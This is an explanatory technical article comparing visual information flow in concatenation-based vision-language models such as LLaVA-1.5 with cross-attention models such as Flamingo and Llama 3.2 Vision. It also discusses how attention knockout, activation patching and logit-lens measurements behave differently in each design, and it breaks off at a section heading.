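# How visual information flows in vision-language models that use token concatenation and in those that use cross-attention

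## What are the two ways of feeding an image into a language model?

A vision-language model combines a language model with an image encoder so that it can answer questions about images in text. The two main designs are token concatenation and cross-attention. In token concatenation, the model converts the image into extra tokens and places them in the input sequence with the words of the question, and they pass through every layer as the words do. In cross-attention, the image stays outside the sequence, and extra layers inside the language model add information from the image to the model's representations of the words.

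Models of both kinds can caption photographs and read charts, and a user could hardly tell them apart by their replies. But visual information takes different paths inside them, and most findings about those paths come from concatenation models. Whether these findings also hold for cross-attention models depends on which vectors exist at each layer and which vectors can affect which others.

### The machinery that both designs share

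A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of them, it computes a probability for every possible next token; a program picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on vision-language models, writes the probability of a whole text as a product of such steps:

p(t₁, …, tₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

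A vision-language model also conditions each token on the image, so each factor becomes p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, image). Both designs do this, but they differ in how the image enters the calculation.

Nearly all language models in use are transformers. A transformer replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in a mid-sized model), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position rather than overwriting it, and this running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final input token, called the answer position, into a score for each entry in the vocabulary and uses these scores to choose the next token.

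A layer has two parts. The first is self-attention, which carries information from position to position. From the vector xⱼ at each position the layer computes, by multiplication with learned matrices, a query qⱼ, a key kⱼ and a value uⱼ. To update position i, it compares the query at i with the key of every position j that is open to it, and converts the results into weights:

αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

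Here d is the length of a key, and softmax turns a set of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. The layer then takes the sum of the values uⱼ, weighted by these numbers, multiplies it by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at i. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own matrices.

A mask determines which positions each position can draw on. Language models use a causal mask, which lets each position draw on itself and earlier positions but not later ones. Without it, a model in training could copy the next word instead of predicting it.

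The second part of the layer is a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. It widens the position's vector, applies a non-linear function and narrows the vector again. Information can therefore move from one position to another only through attention, which is why experiments can trace it by blocking attention.

The image encoder is usually a transformer too. It cuts the picture into small square patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels on a side, projects each patch's pixel values to a vector, and mixes the vectors by self-attention, so that the vector for a patch of fur also reflects the dog around it. CLIP, an encoder used in many of these models, was trained on captioned images to bring the vectors of an image and its own caption closer together and move those of mismatched pairs apart. The encoder's output vectors are the visual features, written together as V below.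 There is one per patch or, in some models, one per learned summary slot. These vectors differ from the language model's in length and in what each number means, so every vision-language model also needs a bridge that makes them usable to the language model.

### Token concatenation in LLaVA-1.5

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA-1.5, an open model with a very simple connection between its image encoder and its language model, as a simple baseline. The encoder, a CLIP transformer, divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 24 rows of 24 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces one feature vector per patch, or 576 in all. A projector, a small two-layer network, converts each vector separately to the length that the language model expects. The language model is Vicuna, which has 32 layers in its 7-billion-parameter version.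 According to *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026), the projector's output lies in Vicuna's input embedding space, so each projected vector has the same form as the vector that stands for a word.

The rest is joining. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024), which builds on LLaVA-1.5, describes the step in those terms: the program concatenates projected features and text tokens and hands the result to the language model, which generates its reply as usual. Writing the image tokens as v₁ to v₅₇₆ and the text tokens as t₁ to tₙ, the input is the single sequence [V, T], with one causal mask over all of it. At an image position i, a layer computes

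vᵢ′ = vᵢ + SelfAttn(vᵢ ; v₁, …, vᵢ)

vᵢ″ = vᵢ′ + FF(vᵢ′)

and at a text position i

tᵢ′ = tᵢ + SelfAttn(tᵢ ; v₁, …, v₅₇₆, t₁, …, tᵢ)

tᵢ″ = tᵢ′ + FF(tᵢ′)

The layer takes its keys and values from the vectors after the semicolon, FF is the feed-forward network, and the formulas omit the normalisation (rescaling of vectors) before each step. Both pairs of equations use the same matrices, and Vicuna has no parts reserved for images. A single softmax distributes a text token's attention over both image and text, so more weight on one means less on the other.

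In a model that uses token concatenation, the vectors at the image positions change from layer to layer. By layer 10, the vector for a patch has gone through ten feed-forward networks and ten rounds of attention to other patches, so a word that attends to it there gets different information from what the projector produced. The causal mask also treats the patches unequally. The model reads them row by row, so the top left patch cannot attend to any other patch, while the bottom right patch can attend to all of them. This matters less than it sounds, because the encoder has already mixed the patches without a causal mask. Text that comes before the image, such as a general instruction, can change the image positions, but the question cannot, because it comes after the image.

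Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. In the first, they trained only the projector, on 558,000 pairs of images and captions, to align the visual features with the language model's word embeddings. In the second, they also trained the language model, on 665,000 examples of instructions and replies about images. This stage adapted Vicuna's weights to the image tokens, so what researchers find inside LLaVA-1.5 is partly a result of it. The projector seems to contribute less than one might expect. The original LLaVA used a single matrix as its projector, and when Liu and colleagues replaced it with two layers, the score on MME, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about images, rose only from 1,323.8 to 1,355.2.

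### Cross-attention in Flamingo

In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind had a different goal. They wanted to add vision to the lab's costly Chinchilla language models without disturbing what those models had learned. So they froze both the language model and the image encoder, meaning that training left all their weights unchanged, and trained only two new components between them.

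The first is a resampler. Flamingo's encoder produces a grid of features whose size varies with the input, and for video it produces one grid per sampled frame. The resampler always reduces these features to 64 vectors. It passes 64 learned query vectors through six layers of attention over the features, and each query comes out as a summary. These summaries are the V that the language model has access to. A summary has no fixed place in the image, which matters for tracing where in the image a model's evidence came from.

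The second component is a set of new layers, placed between the frozen ones. They use cross-attention, which is the same arithmetic as self-attention with one change: the queries come from the text vectors, and the keys and values come from V. If y is the residual stream at a text position, an added layer computes

y′ = y + tanh(a) · CrossAttn(y, V)

y″ = y′ + tanh(b) · FF(y′)

and passes y″ to the next frozen layer, which carries out ordinary self-attention over text positions alone. The numbers a and b are gates. Each is a single learned number, and the function tanh squeezes it into the range between −1 and 1, so that it scales what the added layer contributes.

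V has no update equation because the 64 vectors stay as the resampler produced them. Each added layer computes its own keys and values from these vectors, so later layers use the same image representation as earlier ones, though they may extract different information from it. This is the biggest difference from LLaVA-1.5, where each layer updates the image states along with the text states.

Both gates start at zero, and tanh(0) is 0, so each added layer initially contributes nothing and the model produces exactly the same output as the original language model. Without the gates, dozens of new layers with random weights would add noise to the inputs of the frozen layers, which were not trained to handle it and could not adapt. Alayrac and colleagues report that gating made training more stable and the final model better.

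A cross-attention layer can learn even though its output is multiplied by zero at the start of training. Training changes each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. While a is zero, changing the cross-attention matrices has no effect, so they stay the same. Changing a does affect the output, because the slope of tanh at zero is one and the randomly initialised attention already produces a non-zero vector for it to scale. The gate therefore changes first, and the matrices start learning once it is no longer zero. In Flamingo, the gates left zero quickly, with a pattern across depth that a later section describes. A trained gate has the same value for every image and every word, so any selectivity, such as using the image for a question about the picture but not for one about arithmetic, has to come from the attention weights and the values.

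The number of such layers depends on how much compute is available. The smallest Flamingo model, with 3 billion parameters, has one for each of its 24 frozen layers. The 9-billion-parameter model has 10 for its 40 frozen layers, and the largest, with 80 billion parameters, has 12 for its 80.

Flamingo also needs a mask because its designers trained it partly on web pages in which images and text alternate. A tag in the text marks where each image stood. In the added layers, a text token can attend only to the image that most recently preceded it, and a token before the first image can attend to none. Earlier images still influence later tokens indirectly, through self-attention to the text that followed those images. Alayrac and colleagues found that this worked better than letting every token attend to all earlier images. It also let a model trained on at most five images per sequence use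 32.

### Llama 3.2 Vision

Flamingo's weights never became public, so the cross-attention model whose internals most researchers can examine is Llama 3.2 Vision, which Meta released on 25 September 2024 in versions of 11 and 90 billion parameters. The official model card, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, describes it as the text-only Llama 3.1 with a separately trained adapter, a series of cross-attention layers that bring in the output of an image encoder. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the technical report from July 2024, explains how Meta built the adapter.

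The 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision has 40 layers, according to a copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models. Eight are cross-attention layers, at indices 3, 8, 13, 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38, counting from zero. The other 32 are the layers of Llama 3.1. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer. The configuration file matches this spacing, except that the first cross-attention layer comes after three self-attention layers and only one self-attention layer follows the last. The states of the text tokens contain nothing from the image until index 3. Comparing the model's depth with Flamingo's requires some care, because the usual layer count for Llama 3.2 Vision includes the added cross-attention layers and the usual count for Flamingo does not.

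vLLM, a program for running language models, has public code for these layers, and it matches the two equations given for Flamingo: cross-attention scaled by the tanh of one gate, then a feed-forward network scaled by the tanh of another. The code creates both gates at zero. That is weaker evidence about training than it looks, because a program of this kind fills in the trained numbers afterwards. For a text token that has no image open to it, the code also sets the output of both steps to zero, so that the layer leaves the token exactly as it was. The feed-forward step is the bulk of the layer. By the dimensions in the configuration, it accounts for about 176 million of the 218 million weights, so an added layer does a good deal of processing on the text state besides fetching from the image.

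Llama 3.2 Vision has no resampler, so it supplies far more visual features than Flamingo does. It cuts an image into up to four tiles. In the instruction-tuned version, each tile measures 560 by 560 pixels and each patch is 14 pixels wide, which gives 1,600 patches per tile. One more vector summarises the tile, bringing the total to 1,601. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features*, therefore count between 1,601 and 6,404 visual vectors per image. The pretrained version without instruction tuning uses smaller tiles, 448 pixels wide according to PyTorch's *model builders* documentation. An example with that version in Hugging Face's *Mllama* documentation returns 1,025 vectors per tile, which is 32 times 32 plus one.

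Each of these vectors combines outputs from several layers of the encoder. Meta's engineers had observed that encoders trained to match images with captions lose fine detail about where things are, so they took the outputs of layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 31 as well as the final output. Joining these six vectors of 1,280 numbers end to end gives one of 7,680, which a single matrix reduces to the 4,096 that the language model uses. The engineers also added eight layers to the encoder's original 32, giving it 40, which happens to be the number in the language model.

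According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the engineers trained the adapter and the encoder on about six billion image-text pairs and kept the language model frozen. For later fine-tuning on conversations, they replaced the pretrained language model with its instruction-tuned counterpart and froze that too. The report describes models that were still in development two months before the release and used lower image resolutions than the released ones. However, PyTorch's default settings for the released model also keep the language model frozen and leave the encoder and cross-attention layers trainable. If the released model was trained as the report describes, the 32 text layers of Llama 3.2 Vision have never been trained on an image, whereas every layer of LLaVA-1.5's language model has.

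Meta gave several reasons for choosing cross-attention. Teams could develop the language and vision parts in parallel. Performance on pure text could not suffer, because without an image the model is Llama 3.1. The approach also saved computation, because full-resolution images did not have to go through the language model's feed-forward networks. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that images in the training data averaged 2,308 vectors and the accompanying text averaged 192 tokens. Concatenation would give a sequence of 2,500 positions, and self-attention under a causal mask would then compare about 3.1 million pairs of positions in every layer. With cross-attention, each self-attention layer compares about 18,500 pairs, and each added cross-attention layer compares about 443,000 (192 times 2,308). According to Lee and colleagues, the computation required by concatenation generally grows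 with the square of the sequence length, while that required by cross-attention grows in proportion to the number of visual features.

### Which models belong to which design

The field's terms are easy to misread. Lee and colleagues call concatenation models "self-attention-only", while others call them decoder-only or refer to visual prefixes. Vo writes that models typically combine image and text through cross-attention layers inside the language model, which is true of Flamingo but not of LLaVA.

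Some concatenation models also contain cross-attention, which is the most common source of confusion. Salesforce's BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP have a component called the Q-Former between the encoder and the language model. In the Q-Former, a small set of learned queries uses cross-attention to condense the image features into 32 vectors. Hugging Face's Idefics2 does something similar with a resampler like Flamingo's, which produces 64 vectors. All three models then place the condensed vectors in the input sequence, and every layer of the language model processes them with its ordinary self-attention. Liu and colleagues compare the output of InstructBLIP's Q-Former to prefix tuning, in which engineers steer a language model by putting learned vectors in front of its input.

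A model belongs with LLaVA if its visual vectors, after any compression, occupy positions in the sequence, and with Flamingo if text tokens attend to those vectors in added layers. Either kind of model can use a resampler. The first Idefics model, an open imitation of Flamingo from 2023, used one with added cross-attention layers, and its successor used one with concatenation.

| Model | What the language model receives | Where it enters | Design |
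|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 576 patch vectors | Input sequence | Token concatenation |
| LLaVA-OneVision, InternVL3, Qwen2.5-VL | Vectors for patches or merged groups of patches; the number varies with the image | Input sequence | Token concatenation |
| BLIP-2, InstructBLIP | 32 summary slots | Input sequence | Token concatenation |
| Idefics2 | 64 summary slots per image or crop | Input sequence | Token concatenation |
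| Flamingo, first IDEFICS | 64 summary slots | Added gated layers | Cross-attention |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 1,601 to 6,404 vectors (instruction-tuned version) | 8 added gated layers | Cross-attention |

Most of the open models that researchers studied in 2025 and 2026 use concatenation. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (Tartaglini, Grant et al., 2025) tests three widely used models on reading charts. Two of them, LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, take the image as additional tokens in the prompt, while Llama 3.2 uses cross-attention. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) studies Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, which all use concatenation. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, projects patch tokens into the language model's vector space.

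Meta switched designs with its next generation, Llama 4, released in April 2025. Hugging Face's *Llama4* documentation describes it as using early fusion, the usual name for training one model on image and text tokens together from the start. The switch means that research on the cross-attention design relies heavily on a single family of models, released in 2024, whose language layers were frozen while the models learned to use images. It does not necessarily mean that cross-attention gives worse results. Testing that requires comparing models trained alike, which a separate section below covers.

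## Which routes can visual information take in each design, and do the usual measurements mean the same thing?

Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so the masks and the placement of the attention layers determine the possible routes from image to answer before training starts. Experiments are needed to find out which of these routes a trained model uses. But the usual experiments intervene on the attention connections, which differ between the two designs, so the same procedure can have different effects in each.

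### The possible routes

When a prompt has one image followed by a question, the answer position can attend to the image itself, which is the direct route. On the text-mediated route, a question token attends to the image in one layer and the answer position attends to that token in a later layer. The second step needs a later layer because each layer computes its keys and values from the states that the previous layer produced. Visual information can also pass through several question tokens in turn before it reaches the answer position.

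LLaVA-1.5-13B has 40 layers, and both steps are possible in each. The direct route can therefore use any of the 40, and a text-mediated route with one stop can use any of 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs of layers. Llama 3.2 Vision 11B also has 40 layers, but the direct route can use only its eight cross-attention layers. A text-mediated route with one stop needs one of these eight and then a later self-attention layer. There are 29 self-attention layers after the cross-attention layer at index 3, 25 after the one at index 8, and so on down to one after index 38, for a total of 120 pairs.

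These counts do not measure how much information takes each route, but the wiring limits when information can move. In LLaVA, a question token can take up visual information at layer index 0 and pass it on at index 1. In Llama, the earliest possible indices are 3 and 4, and anything a question token takes up at index 38 can reach the answer position only through the last layer, index 39.

In a concatenation model, the patch states change from layer to layer, so information from a patch that shows a dog can spread to other image positions before any word attends to it. Blocking only the dog's own patches at layer 30 could therefore miss some of the information about the dog.

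In a cross-attention model the image features stay fixed, so if the layer at index 33 attends to different patches from the layer at index 8, the difference must come from the layers' own matrices or from the text states that supply the queries. In LLaVA the patch states may also have changed. Late access to the image therefore means something different in each design, because LLaVA's later layers can receive the results of earlier layers' work on the image, while Llama's receive the encoder's features again through new matrices.

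When the question follows the image, it cannot change the image's representation in either design, so the model has to select what is relevant to the question at text positions. Putting the question first lets the image states depend on it, but only with concatenation. When the question comes first, its tokens get no information from the image in either design. In LLaVA, the causal mask prevents it. In cross-attention models, only text from an image's marker up to the next marker can attend to that image, according to PyTorch's *VisionCrossAttentionMask* documentation.

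The rule follows the mask that Alayrac and colleagues designed for Flamingo. However, if two images are adjacent, the text after them can attend to both. A concatenation model has no such restriction, so text can attend directly to every earlier image.

According to Hugging Face, a Llama 3.2 Vision prompt contains a placeholder token wherever an image belongs. The placeholder carries no patch features, but if the mask lets it attend to the image, its state can gather visual information in the cross-attention layers. Later tokens can then attend to it as they would to any other token. Anyone tracing information through the model has to decide whether to count this position as text.

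### What attention knockout removes

Attention knockout blocks chosen attention connections and measures the effect on the model's output. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) applied this method, which came from research on text-only models, to the LLaVA family. Before the softmax, a mask adds 0 to the attention score of each connection that stays open and −∞ to the score of each blocked one. Because e to the power of −∞ is 0, a blocked connection gets no attention weight. For example, the experimenter blocks all connections from image positions to question tokens in some layers, runs the model on the same input, and compares the probability of the original answer with and without the block.

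A large fall in that probability is evidence that the model needed those connections in those layers. A small fall is harder to interpret, because the same information may reach the model before or after the blocked layers, or through other tokens.

*FG-TRACER* (Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues, 2026) applied knockout to both designs by closing entries in the self-attention masks of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL and in the cross-attention masks of Llama 3.2 Vision. The code for an earlier study from the same laboratory, AImageLab's *Tracing Information Flow in LLaMA Vision* (2025), can block four connections in Llama: image to last token, image to question, question to last token, and last token to itself. Blocking image to last token, which is the answer position, tests the direct route, and blocking image to question tests the first step of the text-mediated route.

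In both designs, blocking the flow of information from the question tokens to the last token is a weaker test of the second step than it seems. The block cuts off any visual information that the question tokens hold, but it also cuts off the question itself, so the model will usually fail whichever route the visual information took. A drop in performance suggests that visual information travelled through the question tokens only if performance also drops when the flow from the image to the question is blocked.

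For answers of more than one token, the score needs a correction. If p is the probability of the whole answer, p̂ its probability under the block and L its length in tokens, Saporita and colleagues compute

Δ = 100 · (p̂^(1/L) − p^(1/L)) / p^(1/L)

Their answers to questions about charts average 125 tokens. If a block lowers the probability of every token by 5%, the probability of a whole answer of that length falls by 99.84%, which looks like a collapse. Taking the 125th root of the ratio between the new and old probabilities gives a score of −5%, which matches the change per token.

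A worked example shows what a block does inside one attention head of a concatenation model. Suppose that a question token places 0.6 of its attention on text and 0.4 on the image. Let m_T be the average of the text values, weighted by the attention within the text, and m_I the same for the image. The head's result, before its output matrix, is

o = 0.6 m_T + 0.4 m_I

After the block, the image terms vanish from the softmax and the remaining weights must again add up to 1. Each text weight grows by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, so a word that had a weight of 0.3 now has 0.5. The result becomes

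o′ = m_T, so that o′ − o = 0.4 (m_T − m_I)

The block has removed the image's contribution and also added 0.4 m_T of extra text. This side effect grows with the head's attention to the image. If 0.9 of the attention is on the image, the block makes every text weight ten times larger, and the later layers get an input that may never have occurred in training. Some of the measured damage can come from this amplification rather than from missing visual information. An experimenter could separate the two effects by keeping the original weights and setting only the image values to zero, which leaves 0.6 m_T.

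### When a block leaves nothing to attend to

In a cross-attention layer, all the attention weight is on the image, so o = m_I. Blocking some of the patches works much as before. If the patches that show the dog had 0.3 of the weight, blocking them multiplies the weights on the other patches by 1/0.7, or about 1.43. All the freed weight goes to those patches, whereas in LLaVA part of it would go to text.

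Blocking the whole image, however, leaves no weights to rescale. Every term in the softmax is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. The result is NaN ("not a number"), which spreads to everything calculated from it. Programs therefore need a special rule for an empty row, where a text token cannot attend to any visual feature, and the effect of blocking the whole image depends on that rule.

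PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.modules.transformer* handles empty rows in the attention mask of its general cross-attention layer by temporarily unmasking them to avoid NaN values. It then sets the attention and feed-forward outputs for those tokens to zero, so the layer leaves their states unchanged. Compared with the LLaVA example, this removes the visual contribution without increasing any text weight. But it also removes the feed-forward contribution, which would otherwise change the text state as well.

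The vLLM code for Llama 3.2 Vision also multiplies both outputs by a mask, but that mask is zero only for requests that contain no image. If a request has an image, the mask is one for all its tokens, even those that cannot attend to any image. If a researcher blocked the cross-attention entries for one question token in this code, the mask would not zero that token's outputs, and the result would depend on the underlying attention routine. PyTorch's version would zero them, but only if the entries were already blocked in the mask that enters the layer. It checks for empty rows before it reaches the point inside the attention function where later blocks would be applied, so those blocks would not affect the check.

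Other outcomes are possible. Many programs block a connection by adding a very large negative number to its score instead of −∞. If every score in a row gets this number, rounding makes the scores equal, and the softmax spreads the weight evenly. Each of 1,601 features then gets a weight of 1/1,601, so the supposedly blocked token receives the plain average of the image's values. Alternatively, the code may set only the attention output to zero and let the feed-forward network run. The network would then process a text state without the visual input it had in training and add the result to the stream.

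Saporita and colleagues say they set the cross-attention entries to −∞, but they describe no rule for empty rows. They obtained usable probabilities, so NaN cannot have reached the output. It is unclear which of the other outcomes occurred, and this matters more for the size of the effects in Llama than for their approximate depth. It is therefore risky to compare the height of a curve for Llama with one for LLaVA, even though both show a percentage change in the same score.

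With all eight cross-attention layers blocked for every token, the model's output should be the same for any two images. If it differs, visual information is still getting through. If the feed-forward steps in those layers are also turned off, the output should match that of the language model without the added layers.

### How many layers a window covers

Blocking a single layer often has little effect, because neighbouring layers can supply the same information. Experimenters therefore block a window of consecutive layers and move that window up through the model. For all their models, Saporita and colleagues used a window of nine layers centred on the layer being tested.

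In LLaVA-1.5-13B, such a window covers nine layers in which text can attend to the image. In Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, the cross-attention layers are five apart, so the window covers only one or two of them. A window centred on index 13, a cross-attention layer, runs from 9 to 17 and includes no other cross-attention layer, while a window centred on index 14 runs from 10 to 18 and includes both 13 and 18. Away from the ends of the model, the block is therefore weakest exactly when it is centred on a cross-attention layer. If the window stops at the model's first and last layers, 28 of the 40 possible centres cover two cross-attention layers and 12 cover one. This variation alone can cause small dips and rises in a layer-by-layer curve.

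The window also makes it harder to locate an effect. In Llama, blocking a window centred on layer index 10 can lower the answer's probability even though that layer has no access to the image, because the window includes the cross-attention layers at indices 8 and 13. Blocking the eight cross-attention layers one at a time, and then in groups, is a better way to find where visual information enters.

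The supplementary material of *FG-TRACER* repeats the experiment on Llama with windows of 3 to 15 layers. The spacing of the cross-attention layers gives the number that each window blocks, away from the ends of the model:

| Window size | Layers with access to the image, LLaVA-1.5-13B | Layers with access to the image, Llama 3.2 Vision 11B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 or 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 or 2 |
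| 9 | 9 | 1 or 2 |
| 11 | 11 | 2 or 3 |
| 15 | 15 | 3 |

Saporita and colleagues found the same overall pattern at every window size, with larger effects for larger windows. They preferred nine layers because windows of three or five mainly showed local effects, while windows of 11 or 15 suppressed too much. The agreement across sizes makes it unlikely that the window created their main pattern in Llama, but it doesn't make the heights comparable across models. For Llama, windows of five or 15 layers have an advantage over windows of nine because they block the same number of cross-attention layers wherever they are centred.

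A nine-layer window blocks 22.5% of LLaVA's opportunities to attend to the image (nine of 40 layers) and 12.5% or 25% of Llama's (one or two of eight cross-attention layers), so the proportions are closer than the counts. The proportion is the better guide if each layer supplies a small share of the visual information. If a single layer can supply all of it, the number of layers left open matters more, and LLaVA has 31 while Llama has six or seven. The same issue comes up within Llama, where the window blocks seven or eight self-attention layers when the target is text but only one or two cross-attention layers when the target is the image.

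### Activation patching

Knockout shows whether a model needs a connection. Activation patching tests whether a particular internal state carries the effect, by copying that state from one run into another. Liu, Zhong and colleagues used patching in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) on five models, four with concatenation and one, Llama 3.2 Vision, with cross-attention. They asked yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in the picture and ran each model three times. The first run was normal. In the second, they added enough random noise to all the visual tokens to reduce the model's accuracy to chance. In the third, they kept the noise but restored the output of one component (the attention or feed-forward part of one layer) to its value from the first run.

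Their measure Δ is the score of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one at the answer position. The indirect effect of a component is

IE = Δ_patched − Δ_corrupt

and dividing it by the total effect, Δ_clean − Δ_corrupt, puts different questions on one scale. Suppose that Δ is 3 in the normal run, −1 with noise and 1 after the restoration. The indirect effect is 2, the total effect is 4, and the component has restored half of what the noise destroyed.

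Liu and colleagues point out that each way of feeding in the image needs its own patching interface. In a concatenation model, the noise goes into the vectors at the image positions before the first layer. A cross-attention model has no patch vectors there, so the natural equivalent is to add noise to the features that the cross-attention layers use. In Llama, the states at indices 0, 1 and 2 are then identical in the normal and noisy runs because no image information has entered yet. Restoring them changes nothing, so their indirect effect is exactly zero, whatever the model has learned. In LLaVA, any layer can have an effect, including the first.

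Restoring a component can also affect different positions in the two designs. A LLaVA layer's output includes the image positions, and restoring it at those positions can repair the patch states that later layers attend to. A large effect may therefore come from processing the image or from moving its content into text, and separating the two requires patching the image and text positions separately. Llama's components write only to text positions, so if restoring the attention output at index 13 repairs the answer, it has put visual information back into the states of those text tokens.

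With cross-attention, an experimenter can also test one layer's access to the image in isolation, by giving that layer the clean features and the other seven the noisy ones. In a concatenation model such as LLaVA, the nearest equivalent is to restore the clean keys and values at the image positions in a single layer. But these come from patch states that all the earlier layers helped to build, so the test would also include those layers' effects.

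### The logit lens and the share of attention

The logit lens turns an intermediate state into words. It applies the model's last two steps, the final normalisation and the output matrix, to the state h after an earlier layer l:

ŷₗ = OutputMatrix(Norm(hₗ))

If "dog" gets the highest score halfway through the model, the state at that layer already points towards "dog". The method assumes that words have roughly the same directions in intermediate states as in final ones. When it returns nonsense, the information may still be present in another form.

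At text positions, this method works the same way in both designs. Liu and colleagues, for example, use it to measure how much each layer raises or lowers the correct answer's score relative to the wrong one. Separating the effect by layer is more informative in Llama, because the attention output of a cross-attention layer is a weighted sum of image values only, while a LLaVA layer combines text and image values in the same sum.

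The two designs can't be compared directly at image positions. LLaVA-1.5-13B has 576 patch positions after each of 40 layers, or 23,040 states per image, and an experimenter can map the resulting words back onto the picture. Llama 3.2 Vision has no patch positions in its text sequence, only a placeholder that gives at most one reading per layer for the entire image, so the words can't be mapped to parts of the picture. A program could apply the output matrix directly to the visual features, since they have the same length as the text states, 4,096. But the features reach the text only through the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers, and nothing in training pushes them to align with the vocabulary.

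A closer substitute would take one patch's value at one cross-attention layer, apply that layer's output matrix and gate, and project the result onto the vocabulary. This would show which words the patch promotes when a text token attends to it. It would give up to eight readings per patch, one for each cross-attention layer. Each describes what the patch contributes to the text at that layer, not a state that develops across layers. Llama has no image positions where object names could gradually form, so not finding them is no evidence about how the model recognises objects.

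The share of attention on the image has a similar problem. In a concatenation model, it is the sum of a text token's attention weights over all image positions, and it can range from 0 to 1. Even there, it is a rough measure. With 576 image tokens and 64 text tokens, even attention would place 0.9 on the image, so a share of 0.4 means the head gives text more weight than even attention would. A token with a high attention weight also contributes little if its value vector is small.

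In a cross-attention layer the share is always 1. The weights have to add up to 1 and only visual features are available, even when the word is "the" and the picture is irrelevant to it. A comparison that reports more attention to images in Llama than in LLaVA would be reporting the wiring. What can vary in Llama is which patches get the weight and how much the layer changes the text state. With y as the text state, a useful quantity is

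‖tanh(a) · CrossAttn(y, V)‖ / ‖y‖

the length of the gated visual contribution relative to the length of the state that it joins. An equivalent for LLaVA is the length of the image's part of the attention output relative to the text state. Neither ratio proves that the answer depends on the contribution, but at least both measure the same kind of thing.

### Text without an image

When a prompt contains no image, a cross-attention model can skip the added layers. PyTorch's cross-attention layer returns its input unchanged if it gets no visual features, and vLLM skips cross-attention when no request in a batch has an image. Llama 3.2 Vision 11B then uses only its 32 text layers. If Meta kept these layers frozen throughout training, they produce the same output as the corresponding Llama 3.1 model for the same tokens, apart from rounding.

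The guarantee also covers the model's internal computation. The attention heads that Llama 3.1 uses to recall a fact or copy a name do the same thing in Llama 3.2 Vision on the same text, and only their layer numbers change. Text layer t of Llama 3.1, counting from zero, is at index t + ⌊(t + 1)/4⌋ in the vision model, where the brackets mean rounding down, so layer 16 becomes index 20. Anyone can test the premise by comparing the two models' weights.

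When an image is present, the text layers keep their original weights but receive different inputs. From index 3 onwards, the cross-attention layers have changed the text states, so a frozen head may attend to different words. The head cannot have learned a new function for images, so if it carries visual information to the answer position, it does so with matrices learned from text. The cross-attention layers must have learned to write that information in a form that the frozen layers can use.

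This guarantee does not hold for LLaVA-1.5, because the second stage of its training changed the language model's weights. Its behaviour on plain text may differ from Vicuna's, and a circuit found in Vicuna needs to be tested again in LLaVA. Removing the image from the prompt is therefore a different control in each design. It recovers the original language model in Llama, but in LLaVA it shows how a model altered by training on images behaves on text. Using a blank grey image doesn't recover the original language model in either design, because the image still supplies visual features and, in Llama, still activates all eight cross-attention layers.

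## How does visual information travel when image tokens sit in the sequence?

The usual account of concatenation models comes from knockout experiments that Zhang and colleagues ran on four LLaVA models in 2024. In that account, early layers move general information about the image into the question tokens, somewhat later layers add information about the objects the question mentions, and middle layers pass the result to the answer position. Later experiments confirmed that visual information can travel through the question tokens. They also showed that in some models it goes directly from the image tokens to the answer position for some tasks, and that in two models most of it goes through a single token.

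### The account from LLaVA

Zhang and colleagues took their questions from GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. They chose six types, such as "What was used to make the door, wood or metal?" and "In which part of the image is the dog?", with about 920 questions per type on average, and analysed only questions that the model answered correctly. The image always came before the question. The main results are for the 40-layer LLaVA-1.5-13B, and the other three models gave similar results.

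Stopping the question tokens from attending to the image lowered the probability of the correct answer most for blocks centred on layers 0 to 4, by about 60% on average. There was a second drop around layer 10, averaging about 21% for four of the six question types and less for the other two, which ask about two objects. These are relative changes, so a 60% drop takes a probability of 0.9 down to 0.36.

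GQA marks where each object is in the picture, so the researchers could block the patches showing the objects in the question separately from all the others. Blocking the other patches caused most of the damage in the earliest layers, and blocking the object patches caused most of it around layer 10. This is the evidence that general information arrives before specific information. The evidence for the general stage is weaker because the other patches far outnumber the object patches in most pictures, so blocking them also inflates the remaining attention weights more. The effect was also smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

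Blocking attention from the answer position to the question tokens lowered the correct answer's probability by up to 30%, mainly in the middle layers. Blocking attention from the answer position to the image had almost no effect, except for a slight drop on the question type that includes the location of the dog. In the logit lens, the probability of the correct lower-case word at the answer position also changed around the middle of the model, rising from near zero to between 20% and 70%, before the capitalised form replaced it in later layers. The answer is therefore present about halfway through LLaVA-1.5-13B, and the later layers, among other things, capitalise it.

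### What the image positions contain

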